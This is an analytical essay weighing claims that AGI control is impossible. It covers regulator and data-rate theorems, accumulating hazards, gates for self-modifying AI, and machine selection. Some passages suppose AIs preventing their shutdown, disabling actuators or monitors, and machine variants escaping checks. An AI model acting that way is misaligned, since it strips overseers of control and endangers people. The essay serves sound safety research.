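Ellen cites "good regulators" to support his suspected limit on modelling. He is referring to a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The title seems to imply that an AGI would need a model of the whole world to control its effects on the world.

The theorem itself applies only to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". Roughly, Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcomes vary, and they show that the simplest of the most successful regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. They call this mapping from states to actions a model.

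The theorem uses "model" in a weak sense. In the numerical example, the rule u = −2x counts as a model when x is near zero, although nobody could reconstruct the system's history from it. If the same action were best in every state, a regulator that always took that action would also count as a model. Because success means little variation in outcomes, a regulator that always produced the same terrible outcome would count as successful. Wikipedia's article *Good regulator theorem* mentions concerns that the proof does not fully support the paper's title. It adds that a classical feedback loop has no explicit model of what it controls, though it may have an implicit one.

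The theorem does not set a maximum on the complexity a regulator can handle, and it does not apply to a regulator that is merely good enough. Ellen has nevertheless described it as a limit on how well a system can model a larger and more complex one. Chin and colleagues more cautiously take it to mean that a decision-maker's model must capture the features *necessary for control*. A thermostat, for example, does not need to model the position of every air molecule. Ellen's argument depends on whether the features necessary for controlling AGI are few enough to model, and the theorem does not settle that.

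### How much information, and how soon

The data-rate theorem gives the exact amount of information a controller needs in linear systems where it receives measurements through a channel of limited capacity. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of the theorem in the early 2000s. If a deviation grows by a factor a at each step, where a is greater than 1, a controller with strong enough corrections can keep it bounded if and only if it receives more than log₂ a bits per step on average. If several independent deviations grow, the bits they need add up, while deviations that shrink by themselves need none.

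In the numerical example, a is 2, so the controller needs more than one bit per step. Two are enough if the disturbance is at most 0.25 and x starts within 0.5 of zero:

1. The sensor divides the range from −0.5 to 0.5 into four equal parts and reports which part x is in. This takes two bits.
2. The controller now knows x to within 0.125. It cancels twice the middle value of that part.
3. The doubled uncertainty is 0.25 and the disturbance adds up to 0.25, so x is again within 0.5 of zero.

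If the sensor reports only which half x is in, the range of possible values grows by 0.25 in each direction at every step and soon exceeds the safe set.

Ellen argues that an AGI's control signals would be "a tiny, tiny subset of all physical signals" and could therefore track few of its effects. But by the data-rate theorem, the information a controller needs depends on how many relevant deviations grow and how fast, not on how many other physical signals there are. Air molecules collide chaotically, so a tiny difference in one molecule's path soon changes the paths of many others, but a thermostat can still control the room's temperature. For chaos to support Ellen's argument, it has to affect a quantity that humans need for survival, and do so faster than the controller can receive and use measurements.

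Delay is a more promising candidate for a limit. In the numerical example, if measurements arrive one step late, the largest disturbance the controller can tolerate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because each disturbance doubles before the controller receives the measurement. Each further step of delay halves this threshold again. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a sharper example, a game in which the agent learns only later which of two states it is in. The safe move in either state would be disastrous in the other. The agent could always move safely if it knew the state immediately, but with the delay no strategy is safe.

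The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in his essay *Control Inversion*, compares a person in charge of superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. If deviations doubled at every step, a controller fifty steps behind could tolerate almost no disturbance. But a slow executive can delegate urgent decisions, as a homeowner delegates heating to a thermostat. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against relying on people to approve each action of a very fast AI, but a weaker one against automatic controllers that people design in advance.

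### Which assumptions carry over to AGI

Some of the assumptions in these theorems suit AGI well. The proof about disturbances of 0.6 allows for the worst possible disturbance at every step. The guarantee for 0.25 also covers the worst case, so it would hold even if a hostile superintelligence chose the disturbances, as long as it could not exceed the limit. But an AGI might be able to exceed that limit, for example by building new machines or disabling the actuators. To use the guarantee, someone would have to show that the AGI cannot do this.

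The numerical example, in which deviations always double, and the data-rate theorem also assume fixed dynamics. An AGI that learns might change how the system behaves, and might even change its own controller. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes AI agents with authority over a controller's settings, goals, tools and structure, but leaves for future work the conditions under which such changes keep the system stable. This is a serious gap because switching between two controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable. Suggested precautions include limiting how fast the agent adapts and setting a minimum time between switches. There is no general guarantee of stability with such agents, but there is also no proof that one is impossible.

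The impossibility result is the hardest to apply to AGI because it requires numbers for the real system. Someone would have to specify which deviations threaten survival, how fast they grow, and how strong the corrections could become. The limit on correction strength must hold for any controller that anyone could ever build, including controllers made of AGI-level machinery. In the example, doubling the controller's strength removed the impossibility at 0.6. If controllers can grow along with the machinery they control, a proof must show that the control required grows faster than the controllers' strength.

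### The hashiness model

Landry and Sandberg try to compare these two rates of growth with their hashiness model. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing one letter of the file changes the code completely. Cryptographers know of no practical way to recover the file from a good hash except to guess files until one produces the same code.

*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* includes Sandberg's outline of the model. It represents the AGI and the system meant to align it as binary functions, which turn strings of zeros and ones into other strings. Each family of functions has two parameters, circuit complexity (roughly the number of logic gates needed to compute it) and hashiness (how thoroughly it mixes information). The aim is to find the limits on yes-or-no tests that could keep the alignment system steering the AGI towards a desired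 output.

Ellen has put the question in more physical terms. Some of the output sequences the machinery could produce would eventually kill all humans, and others would not. If the two kinds form separate regions, a simple controller can keep the machinery well inside the harmless one. If they are so mixed that a tiny change turns a harmless sequence into a lethal one, a controller may need enormous resources to tell them apart. Ellen asks whether a control system that is necessarily simpler than the machinery could do this.

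The public documents do not contain the equations, so nobody outside the project can check a derivation from them. But they are clear enough to show what a proof would have to establish:

- *Every affordable controller fails.* Shannon showed in 1949 that most binary functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. This does not show that a particular function needs one. Even for the hash functions in everyday use, cryptographers assume that they are hard to reverse but have not proved it.
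- *Every AGI is hashy about survival.* The widely used hash function SHA-256 mixes its input very thoroughly, but its output is always 256 bits long. Anyone can predict the length without predicting a single bit. An AGI's behaviour could likewise be unpredictable in detail while its design fixed the features that matter for survival.
- *Feedback does not help.* Predicting a hash is hard, but reading it once it has appeared is easy. The controller in the numerical example never predicts a disturbance and only reacts to the result. So the proof must show that some harm becomes irreversible before a controller could notice and correct it.
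- *The lethal outputs actually occur.* As with undecidable programs, missing some lethal sequences does no harm if the machinery never produces them or the controller blocks doubtful cases.

*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* asks whether the cost of control grows linearly, exponentially or with abrupt transitions. Only exponential growth or an abrupt transition, like the threshold of 0.5 in the example, would support Ellen's thesis, and only for AGIs beyond a certain complexity.

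### Measuring controllability

Researchers can already measure a limited kind of controllability in existing AI models. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation with a model as a control process. The user's prompts are the corrections, and a program scores some property of each reply, such as its formality. A score is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. The controllable set contains the scores reachable from every opening, or in practice from nearly all of them.

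The method needs no knowledge of how a model works, since it estimates these sets from samples. To cover all the reachable outcomes with confidence 1 − δ, ignoring any with a probability below p, it needs a number of samples m of at least

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

where N is the number of categories of outcome, and δ is here the chance that the estimate misses something. With two categories, safe and unsafe, 95% confidence, and p at 1%, 368 samples are enough.

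Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories with a given level of formality, and told them after each attempt whether the result was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B was not. Feedback often made the models overshoot the target. Image models were also hard to control. When the researchers asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best model was typically off by about 3.5.

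Other tasks were easier, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length on request. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were more controllable. But the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much better than the 0.33 that random formality levels would give.

These results are evidence against the idea that a more capable model must be harder to control, at least for simple tasks and small models. They are also a reason not to assume that a model is controllable because it usually follows instructions. But being able to reach any chosen value is different from staying safe. A model that could write only formal stories would fail the formality test but be harmless, while a model that could produce every possible output on request might be very dangerous.

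Cheng and colleagues stress that each guarantee holds only for the prompts, openings and scoring method they used. Each guarantee also leaves out outcomes rarer than p. Lowering p from 1% to one in a million raises the required number of samples from 368 to about 3.7 million. Even then, an AGI that acted many times a second for centuries could produce an outcome too rare for the guarantee to cover.

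## Risk that accumulates over time

Control can fail even if no theorem requires it to, because parts wear out, software has bugs and people make mistakes. Many people doubt that AGI control can last because they think anything that can go wrong eventually will. If every year brings some chance of an irreversible failure, such a failure seems certain in the end. This argument uses only probability, but it doesn't hold if the yearly chance falls quickly enough.

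### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy's comparison of lasting AI safety to perpetual motion is a version of this argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. Slightly shortened, their reconstruction of Yampolskiy's argument has eight:

1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
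2. Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine.
3. AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malicious people.
4. An existential failure allows no second chance.
5. Guaranteeing permanent safety means writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more.
6. Nobody has ever done this with complex software.
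7. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it.
8. A self-modifying system can always store some of its code outside itself, so no guarantee about it can last.

Yampolskiy left premise 6 unstated, and the language models inferred it. He concludes that the control problem is effectively unsolvable in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the premises are true. Premise 5 is too strong, since most bugs could not kill everyone, and the only ones that matter are those that lead to extinction and that nothing else catches in time. Premise 6 describes past software, so it supports a forecast but not a claim of impossibility. Premise 7 rules out certainty, but people might accept a 1% risk. Premise 8 assumes that nothing can stop the system from putting code elsewhere. The arguments about AI that leaves its verified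 class have the same gap. At most, the premises show that nobody can guarantee zero risk.

In *Designing for perpetual control*, Remmelt Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine", which keeps modifying itself in response to the world. If only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of modifications are safe, he suggests, the machine will eventually follow an unsafe one. He thinks "complex evolutionary dynamics" would defeat engineers' attempts to correct its course.

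Even if only a small fraction of possible sequences are safe, failure isn't necessarily likely. Nearly all possible sequences of steering movements would take a car off the road, but drivers don't choose their movements at random. So Ellen's argument depends on the claim that evolution would defeat control of AGI.

### What physics forbids

A proof that long-term AGI control is impossible needs a law that applies to every design, like the laws that rule out perpetual motion. A machine that gave out more energy than it took in would violate the conservation of energy in its first cycle, so nobody has to examine its mechanism to know that it can't work.

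No one has found such a law for safety. Safety is not a conserved quantity, and the second law of thermodynamics allows repairs that keep a system ordered, as long as the system takes in usable energy and gives off waste heat. Living things have copied their genes this way for more than three billion years. An AGI would also have outside energy, so such a law would have to limit what corrections can achieve. Ellen himself says someone would need to derive a "control inequality" that no design can satisfy.

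Correction can greatly reduce some errors. Suppose a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping each year. If a machine keeps three copies and restores them by majority vote at the end of each year, the chance that the majority is wrong in any given year is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. But this works only if the copies fail independently, and a goal that was wrong from the start would be wrong in every copy.

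The comparison also gives no timescale. Friction can act very slowly. The Earth has been spinning for about 4.5 billion years, and its day now lengthens by only about two milliseconds a century. Even if safety always decayed, we would still need to know how fast.

### When small risks add up to certainty

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazards in successive periods. A hazard is the probability that control fails for good in a period if it has held until then. The chance that control lasts for *n* periods is

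P(control lasts *n* periods) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

This formula does not assume that failures are independent, because each hazard already takes into account that control has held so far.

If every hazard is below 1, the chance of lasting forever is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. The proof has two halves:

- *With an infinite sum, there is no chance.* For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h). So the product is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which tends to zero as the sum grows without limit.
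- *With a finite sum, there is some chance.* From some period onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than ½. The chance of failing in any of those periods is at most their sum, so control survives them all with a probability above ½. Only finitely many periods come before them, and control has some chance of surviving each.

| Hazard | Sum of all hazards | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting forever |
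|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | Infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on (10% divided by the number of the century) | Infinite | 74% | 0 |
| 10% in the first century, then half as much in each later century | 20% | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, something can go wrong in every century, but it probably never does. So a proof has to show that no design can make the hazards shrink fast enough, not just that every hazard is above zero.

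In the middle row, failure is certain eventually because the hazard falls too slowly, but control still has a 24% chance of lasting 100 million years. Over hundreds of years, the size of the hazards matters more than whether their infinite sum is finite. For example, to keep the total risk below 1% for 300 years, a constant hazard would have to be below about one in 30,000 a year. An impossibility proof would have to show that no design can keep the total risk that low, whether the hazard is constant or varies over time.

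A commenter under Ellen's 2023 post, *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, suggested that superhuman robustness might make failures so rare that nobody would expect one even on geological timescales. The commenter concluded that Ellen had arguments for practical but not logical unsolvability. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify restricting AI development. He is right about the policy, but his reply doesn't supply the missing limit on hazards.

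A reader of *Designing for perpetual control* objected that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic applies to it. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If their risk of extinction had been 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been practically zero. Anyone looking back would have to see a history in which humans survived, and past survival is little guide to the risks of new technology. Still, the example shows that a system can keep changing for a very long time without a high annual risk, so the argument needs a premise that distinguishes AGI from humanity.

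### Failures with a common cause

People often estimate long-term risk by assuming today's hazard stays the same. This can be badly wrong when failures have a common cause. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of being sound, with no hazard, and a 50% chance of containing a flaw that gives it a 1% hazard every year. The hazard in the first year is 0.5%. If it stayed there, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.7%, but the actual chance is about 50%. After 300 safe years, the hazard has dropped to about 0.05%, because a flawed design would probably have failed by then. The total risk of extinction would still be appalling, but it would level off at about 50% instead of growing towards certainty.

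In 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a target for self-modifying AI that allows for this because it limits only the total chance of failure. He later argued in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that if each self-modification adds a significant, separate chance of catastrophe, the total approaches certainty. He therefore considered statistical tests, such as average performance on a set of problems, unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic.

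If a billion changes carry equal and independent risks, keeping the total risk below 1% requires each risk to be below about one in 100 billion. No practical number of tests could establish that. A proof can cover all billion changes at once. If its assumptions hold, every change is safe, but if they do not, the changes may all fail for the same reason. The total risk therefore depends mainly on the assumptions rather than the number of changes. Whether an AI can prove that its successors are safe is a separate problem.

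Michael Wilson, who directed research at a small AI company, made a similar point on a mailing list. He wrote that any nontrivial uncertainty that compounds with each self-modification would soon make a probabilistic theory of safety useless. He made an exception for flaws that the AGI itself fixes quickly and correctly. The hardest case is a flaw in the part of the AGI that looks for flaws, because the AGI may then approve further mistakes. Wilson preferred provable safety, with several layers of redundancy in case the proof was wrong.

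Another way to limit the total risk is to track the expected margin of safety. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures an AGI's margin of safety, where 0 means that control has failed for good. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, X is expected to stay the same or rise on average. If X starts at 0.9, its average at any later time is at least 0.9. Since X cannot exceed 1, the probability that it is above 0 is at least 90%. So the chance of never failing is at least 90%, even though every step may involve some risk.

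Nobody knows how to measure such a margin for an AGI, let alone keep it from falling. But the example shows that Ellen's evolutionary dynamics would have to rule out every design with such a margin, and every other way of keeping the hazards small.

### Recovery and an end date

The hazard includes only failures that nobody can undo. If control fails once a year and people recover 999 times out of 1,000, the hazard is about 0.1% a year. Koçak and colleagues found that Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who is much more optimistic, disagree mainly about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology.

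LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, with attackers and defenders adapting to each other. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from extinction.

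Both could be right about different failures. Airliners have become many times safer since the 1960s, partly because investigators learned from crashes. Learning from AI failures could reduce later hazards in the same way. But the record of successful countermeasures includes only disasters that humanity survived, so it provides little evidence about a first failure that kills everyone.

People can also limit the total risk by dismantling the AGI on a set date, if they still can. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the risk reaches about 4% after 40 years of operation and stops growing once the AGI is dismantled.

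### A gate for self-modifications

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies the condition of a finite sum to AI that changes itself. At each step *n*, the AI proposes a change to its parameters, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. Let fₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and sₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things of the gate:

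- *Bounded risk:* f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite.
- *Unbounded usefulness:* s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … is infinite, so that the gate never effectively stops accepting safe changes.

As with the gate that Moser and colleagues studied, each condition is easy to meet alone.

Scrivens proves that a broad class of statistical classifiers cannot meet both conditions. A classifier measures some features of each change and uses them to guess whether the change is safe. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of feature values which safe changes can have is also possible for unsafe ones. It also assumes that the two groups are not too different statistically. Then there are constants C and β, with β between 0 and 1, such that

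sₙ ≤ C × fₙ^β

Suppose fₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, so the risk is bounded. One can then choose β so that pβ is also above 1. The limits on sₙ then also have a finite sum, so the gate does not stay useful forever.

A stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. For example, suppose each change gets a single score, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. The best gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts about 9% of safe ones. If the limit is one unsafe change in a million, the best gate accepts about 87 safe changes in a million.

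The paper's main figures follow from this. If the fₙ add up to 1 over a million steps, the best such classifier accepts about 87 safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes, assuming the gate accepts half the safe ones. If the fₙ add up to only 0.01, the same formula gives about two safe changes for the classifier. In three physical systems Scrivens measured, safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, which would make a classifier even less useful.

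The theorem has an exception. If fₙ is 1/(n ln² n), it falls only slightly faster than 1/n, but its sum is finite. The best classifier can then combine bounded risk with unbounded usefulness. Scrivens acknowledges this and relies on the limits for a finite number of steps, which apply to every risk schedule. In the bell-curve example, going from 10,000 steps to a million raises the limit on safe changes only from about 33 to 87.

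### Is the gate "almost surely safe"?

Scrivens writes that bounded risk makes the system "almost surely safe" over infinitely many steps. In probability theory, "almost surely" means with probability 1, and bounded risk does not guarantee that. If the risks of the individual steps add up to a finite total, then with probability 1 the gate accepts only finitely many unsafe changes. But it may still accept one, which is too many if that change is irreversible.

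It does follow that, if no fₙ equals 1, there is a chance above zero that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, which is how Scrivens puts it in the paper's introduction. That chance may be small. In the example with a million steps and a total of 1, it is 37% if every proposed change is unsafe.

In another respect, the condition is stricter than survival requires, because the hazard depends on how often the AI proposes unsafe changes as well as how often the gate accepts them. If the proportion of unsafe proposals halved at every step, a gate that always accepted 1% of them would have a finite total hazard and could accept a constant share of the safe changes forever. An impossibility proof would have to show that an AGI cannot improve its proposals in this way.

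### The escape through verification

Scrivens also proves that a gate can meet both conditions if it accepts only changes that it can verify as safe. In his example, a controller steers a machine past obstacles. The machine stays at least one metre from every obstacle in a list of scenarios that people have checked. Changing the controller's parameters by a distance *d* moves the machine's path by at most 10*d* metres. Any change smaller than 0.1 therefore moves the path by less than a metre, so the machine cannot hit anything in those scenarios. The gate only has to measure each change and accept only those smaller than 0.1, so it never accepts an unsafe one.

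This gate is a yes-or-no rule that uses one feature, the distance from the original controller. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe changes lie within 0.1, so the assumption about overlap is false for that feature. The limit applies only where safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features a rule uses, although Scrivens says that it applies to "any binary decision rule". A classifier that used the right feature could also avoid the limit.

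The proof of safety covers only the listed scenarios, so adding an obstacle means checking the controller again. In a test on GPT-2, an early language model, Scrivens counted a modified version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original level. All 50 modifications tested inside the accepted region passed, but a model that gave fluent instructions for making a weapon could pass too. The size of the region was also based on an estimate from sample modifications, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being accurate.

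Scrivens (2026) reports in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* that eighteen classifier configurations failed to meet the two conditions on a small self-improving controller. Scrivens also tested a larger language model, and says this test validates the verification mechanism but not the adequacy of the safety check. A stricter check with 50 prompts caught 20 violations that a simpler one had missed, so the number of false acceptances a gate has can depend on how safety is defined.

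The accepted regions are also small. When Scrivens calculated them from theory for four language-model architectures, they had room for only about 2 to 12 training steps. To go further, the AI would need a new starting point, which someone would have to verify. Until then, the gate could accept infinitely many changes while the AI stayed almost where it started, so the 500,000 accepted changes don't amount to 500,000 improvements.

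These limits mean the method is far from a safe AGI, but they do not support Ellen's thesis. Verification can remove the separate risk from each change, as Yudkowsky wanted, but the risk that the assumptions are wrong remains. One assumption is that the hardware keeps running the gate correctly, and each year could bring a new risk that it won't.

Even if every gate had to be a classifier, catastrophe would not follow, because a gate could stop accepting changes. A proof of extinction would have to show that an AGI must keep changing, that nobody can verify or repair enough of the changes, and that the remaining changes keep the hazard too high. Landry and Ellen think natural selection among machines would have these effects.

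## Whether selection must lead to human extinction

Suppose two factories make pumps for an economy that runs without people. Each factory copies its own design. The pumps work equally well, but one design leaks a vapour that happens to keep moisture off nearby machines. The factory that makes it therefore breaks down less often, and over the years it makes more pumps than the other. No machine planned this or keeps track of the vapour. If the vapour is poisonous to people, the air gets worse for them as the pumps spread.

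Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that changes like this would happen throughout any self-maintaining machinery, and that together they would make the planet fit for machines but not for people. They call this *substrate-needs convergence*, where a substrate is the material that makes up a system. The introduction to the essay series *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life.

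### The premises

Will Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, set out the argument in nine steps, with Ellen's help, and took no position on whether it is true. Ellen gives a fuller and more recent version in *Deconfusing AI and evolution*. Combined and shortened, the argument goes as follows:

| | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machinery learns, maintains itself and makes its own parts without humans | Definitional |
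| 2 | Parts wear out, and their replacements vary | Empirical |
| 3 | Variants that cause conditions favouring their own persistence spread | Derived from 1 and 2, if new parts inherit the differences |
| 4 | Those conditions lie outside what humans can survive | Empirical |
| 5 | Built-in correction cannot stop this | Supposed to be derived from limits on control |
| 6 | So the machinery eventually kills everyone | Derived from 1 to 5 |

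Ellen says that anyone who denies that the machinery would evolve has to assume that none of its quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage. That assumption would be absurd, but it isn't needed, because evolution also requires new parts to inherit the differences. A scratch might make one chip last longer, but the next chip won't have the scratch if the factory prints it from the original pattern. Similarly, a crop can't evolve on a farm if the farmer buys new seed every year.

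Ellen answers that existing hardware would influence how new hardware is made, since no human would be involved. He therefore counts every stable configuration in the hardware as "code" that selection can act on. This is plausible for some parts, such as the pumps. But how much of the variation new parts would inherit is an empirical question, and designers could reduce that inheritance by making every part from a verified master copy.

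Petillo regards the conflict between the needs of machines and humans as uncontroversial. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives as its main example that silicon melts at about 1,400 °C and computers run best when very cold, while people need roughly room temperature all their lives. But steelworks heat metal to similar temperatures in towns where people live, and Ellen says that today's world may already suit machines in contained places such as mines, silicon refineries and server rooms. Machines therefore need extreme conditions in some places, but not necessarily everywhere. Ellen's other reason, that the atoms and energy that sustain people are not available to the machinery, is more convincing, because the two could then compete even if both needed mild temperatures.

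Landry estimates that selection would cause extinction in under 500 years. To support a limit of hundreds of years, Ellen says that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years, and that if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Growth of 3% a year would multiply energy use by about 140,000 in that time, which could produce that much heat. Growth of 1% a year would multiply it by only 54 and warm the planet by a degree or two. The trend also comes from economies run by humans, so it is not evidence about selection among machines. Ordinary chips fail far below the melting point of lead, so selection would be unlikely to favour machines that made the planet that hot, though people would die long before then.

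### Selection without a plan

People often confuse this argument with *instrumental convergence*, a better-known idea about what AIs would plan. People with very different goals often seek money because it helps with almost anything. Similarly, AIs with very different goals might all plan to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching them off.

Substrate-needs convergence doesn't require a plan, as the leaky pumps show. Giving an AI better goals might therefore prevent harmful plans, but it would not remove selection. Petillo's *Lenses of Control* (2024) describes the argument as an extension of instrumental convergence, with the added claim that the pull towards growth eventually overrides the AI's original goals.

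An AI that plans could also work against selection, as doctors do when they combine antibiotics to keep resistant bacteria from taking over. Its success would depend on how fast harmful variants spread and how fast it could remove them.

### A model of selection and correction

Suppose a harmful variant is rare and grows by 5% a generation relative to other parts. In each generation, the machinery's checks remove a fraction *c* of its copies. The variant's numbers are then multiplied each generation by

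1.05 × (1 − c)

The variant declines if this is below 1, which requires *c* to be above 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. The variant therefore declines even if the checks miss 95% of the copies in each generation.

Without checks, a variant that starts as one part in a million makes up half of all parts after about 280 generations. If checks remove 4% of its copies each generation, this takes about 1,700 generations. If they remove 10%, the variant declines by 5.5% each generation.

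It never quite disappears, because mistakes keep producing new copies. If a proportion *u* of all parts newly becomes harmful in each generation, the harmful proportion settles at

u / (1 − 1.05 × (1 − c))

If *u* is one in a million and *c* is 10%, this is about 18 in a million. An economy with a billion parts would then always contain about 18,000 harmful ones. Leaky pumps scattered across the planet might do little damage, but if each harmful part could release a deadly virus, one might be enough to kill everyone. A proof of extinction therefore has to show either that lethal variants escape the checks often enough to spread, or that even a low proportion of them would be enough to kill everyone.

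The real growth rate would not stay at 5%. Ellen stresses that a variant's advantage depends on its surroundings, and gives the example of the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects people against malaria, which is no advantage where there is no malaria. Checks that remove 10% of copies can hold down a variant that grows by 5%, but not one whose growth jumps to 20% when circumstances change.

Ellen also expects machines to evolve much faster than living things. He quotes a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky that a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Software can spread across existing hardware in milliseconds, without waiting for a new generation of machines. Factories might reproduce hardware within weeks, and the machinery would start with abilities that its builders had already given it. In the model, faster copying means more growth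 between checks, so each check has to catch a larger share:

| Growth between checks | Share of copies the checks must remove |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| Twofold | 50% |
| Tenfold | 90% |
| Thousandfold | 99.9% |

More frequent checks can help even in the last row, which looks hopeless. Software that doubles every minute grows about a thousandfold in ten minutes, but a check every minute has to remove only half of the copies to prevent this growth. The machinery could also require permission for every copy. Mines and factories can't double every minute, and changing the whole planet takes a lot of them.

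### Variants that escape the checks

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues that error correction favours the variants it can't detect. It removes the harmful variants it detects and leaves the others to multiply, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria.

Suppose one of 1,000 harmful parts is undetectable, and the checks remove 99% of the detectable ones in each generation. If the survivors grow by 5% per generation, about 90% of the harmful parts are undetectable after two generations, so Ellen is right about the direction of selection. But only about one harmful part is left. The undetectable kind needs about 140 generations to reach 1,000, and in that time someone could add a different check, which would only have to catch 5% of its copies per generation to make it decline. Being undetectable may also slow its growth, and if that cancels the 5%, the undetectable kind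 doesn't spread.

A variant becomes more common as it spreads, which makes it easier to notice. Someone counting the pumps would see the leaky design taking over without knowing why. Counting wouldn't reveal tiny differences between parts that look the same. Ellen (2025) points out in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that evolution acts through all the physical interactions of the parts, while a control algorithm runs only in the digital hardware. Some inherited differences could therefore go undetected by any count, but a proof would still have to show that some of these are lethal and keep spreading.

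Selection also acts on the checks themselves, which is the most serious difficulty for correction. Evolution preserves the human immune system because it helps people survive and have children, but checks that protect humans use up the machinery's energy and materials without helping it reproduce. Ellen says the humans would be parasites in evolutionary terms. He compares the checks to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove them.

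Petillo compares harmful variants to cancer cells, which the immune system usually suppresses but which sometimes kill their host. Elephants have many times more cells than people but don't get much more cancer, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying. This shows that correction can keep up with size, but it doesn't answer Ellen's point, because suppressing cancer helps elephants reproduce.

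One answer is to make the machinery's survival depend on human survival. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suggested systems that monitor humanity and shut the AI down if people come to harm. Petillo thinks a similar dependence gives humanity some hope of not destroying the natural world, since people die if their environment does. Selection would still favour parts that disabled their monitors, but other monitors could remove those parts like any other harmful variant.

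Ellen objects that any controller able to keep up with the machinery would also have to learn and to maintain itself. It would then be another fully autonomous AI and would need its own controller, and so on forever. But there is no infinite regress if controllers can check each other. For example, living cells have enzymes that repair DNA, including the genes for those same enzymes.

### Exact copies and layers of defence

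A commenter under *The convergent dynamic we missed* proposed that many copies of an AI could repeatedly compare their entire software and deactivate any copy that had changed. They could do this by comparing hash codes. A random error has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of leaving a good 256-bit hash code unchanged, which is negligible in practice.

Ellen replied that this works for flipped bits but not for more ambiguous errors, such as false statements by a neural network or the combined effects of automated factories. He is right that an unchanged program can do harm in new circumstances. But exact copying prevents selection among copies of that program, because the copies have no differences to inherit. Selection would have to act on what the AI learns, on its hardware, or on how the two are connected.

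Another commenter suggested 100 layers of defence, each reporting failures in the others. Landry had already argued, in reply to someone else, that engineering disasters happen where nobody thought to look, and that stacking one control process on another doesn't fix this. His example was the panel that blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, even though Boeing was supposed to have tightened its controls after two fatal crashes. This is a good example of a shared blind spot, but everyone on that flight survived, and inspectors then checked other aircraft for the same fault. The example would support the claim of extinction only if the first such failure killed everyone.

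A third reply to Landry and Ellen is that a well-meaning superintelligence would understand their argument and shut itself down in time. Petillo thinks this might work while the AI is still in a laboratory. Once it has spread around the world, a shutdown could make matters worse by leaving behind the parts that are hardest to switch off.

### Whether control keeps pace with complexity

Petillo identifies the claim about correction as the main point of disagreement. In his version, an AI needs strictly more control to preserve its goals than any type of system can have. He writes that proving this is beyond the scope of his essay, which aims only to show that the argument is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that it used an unfamiliar analytical language and that there was no point in moving on to the formal reasoning until people understood the premises.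 Petillo later said that someone else was working on a proof.

In the same discussion, Petillo offered a formula to describe the problem:

y = x^a − x^b

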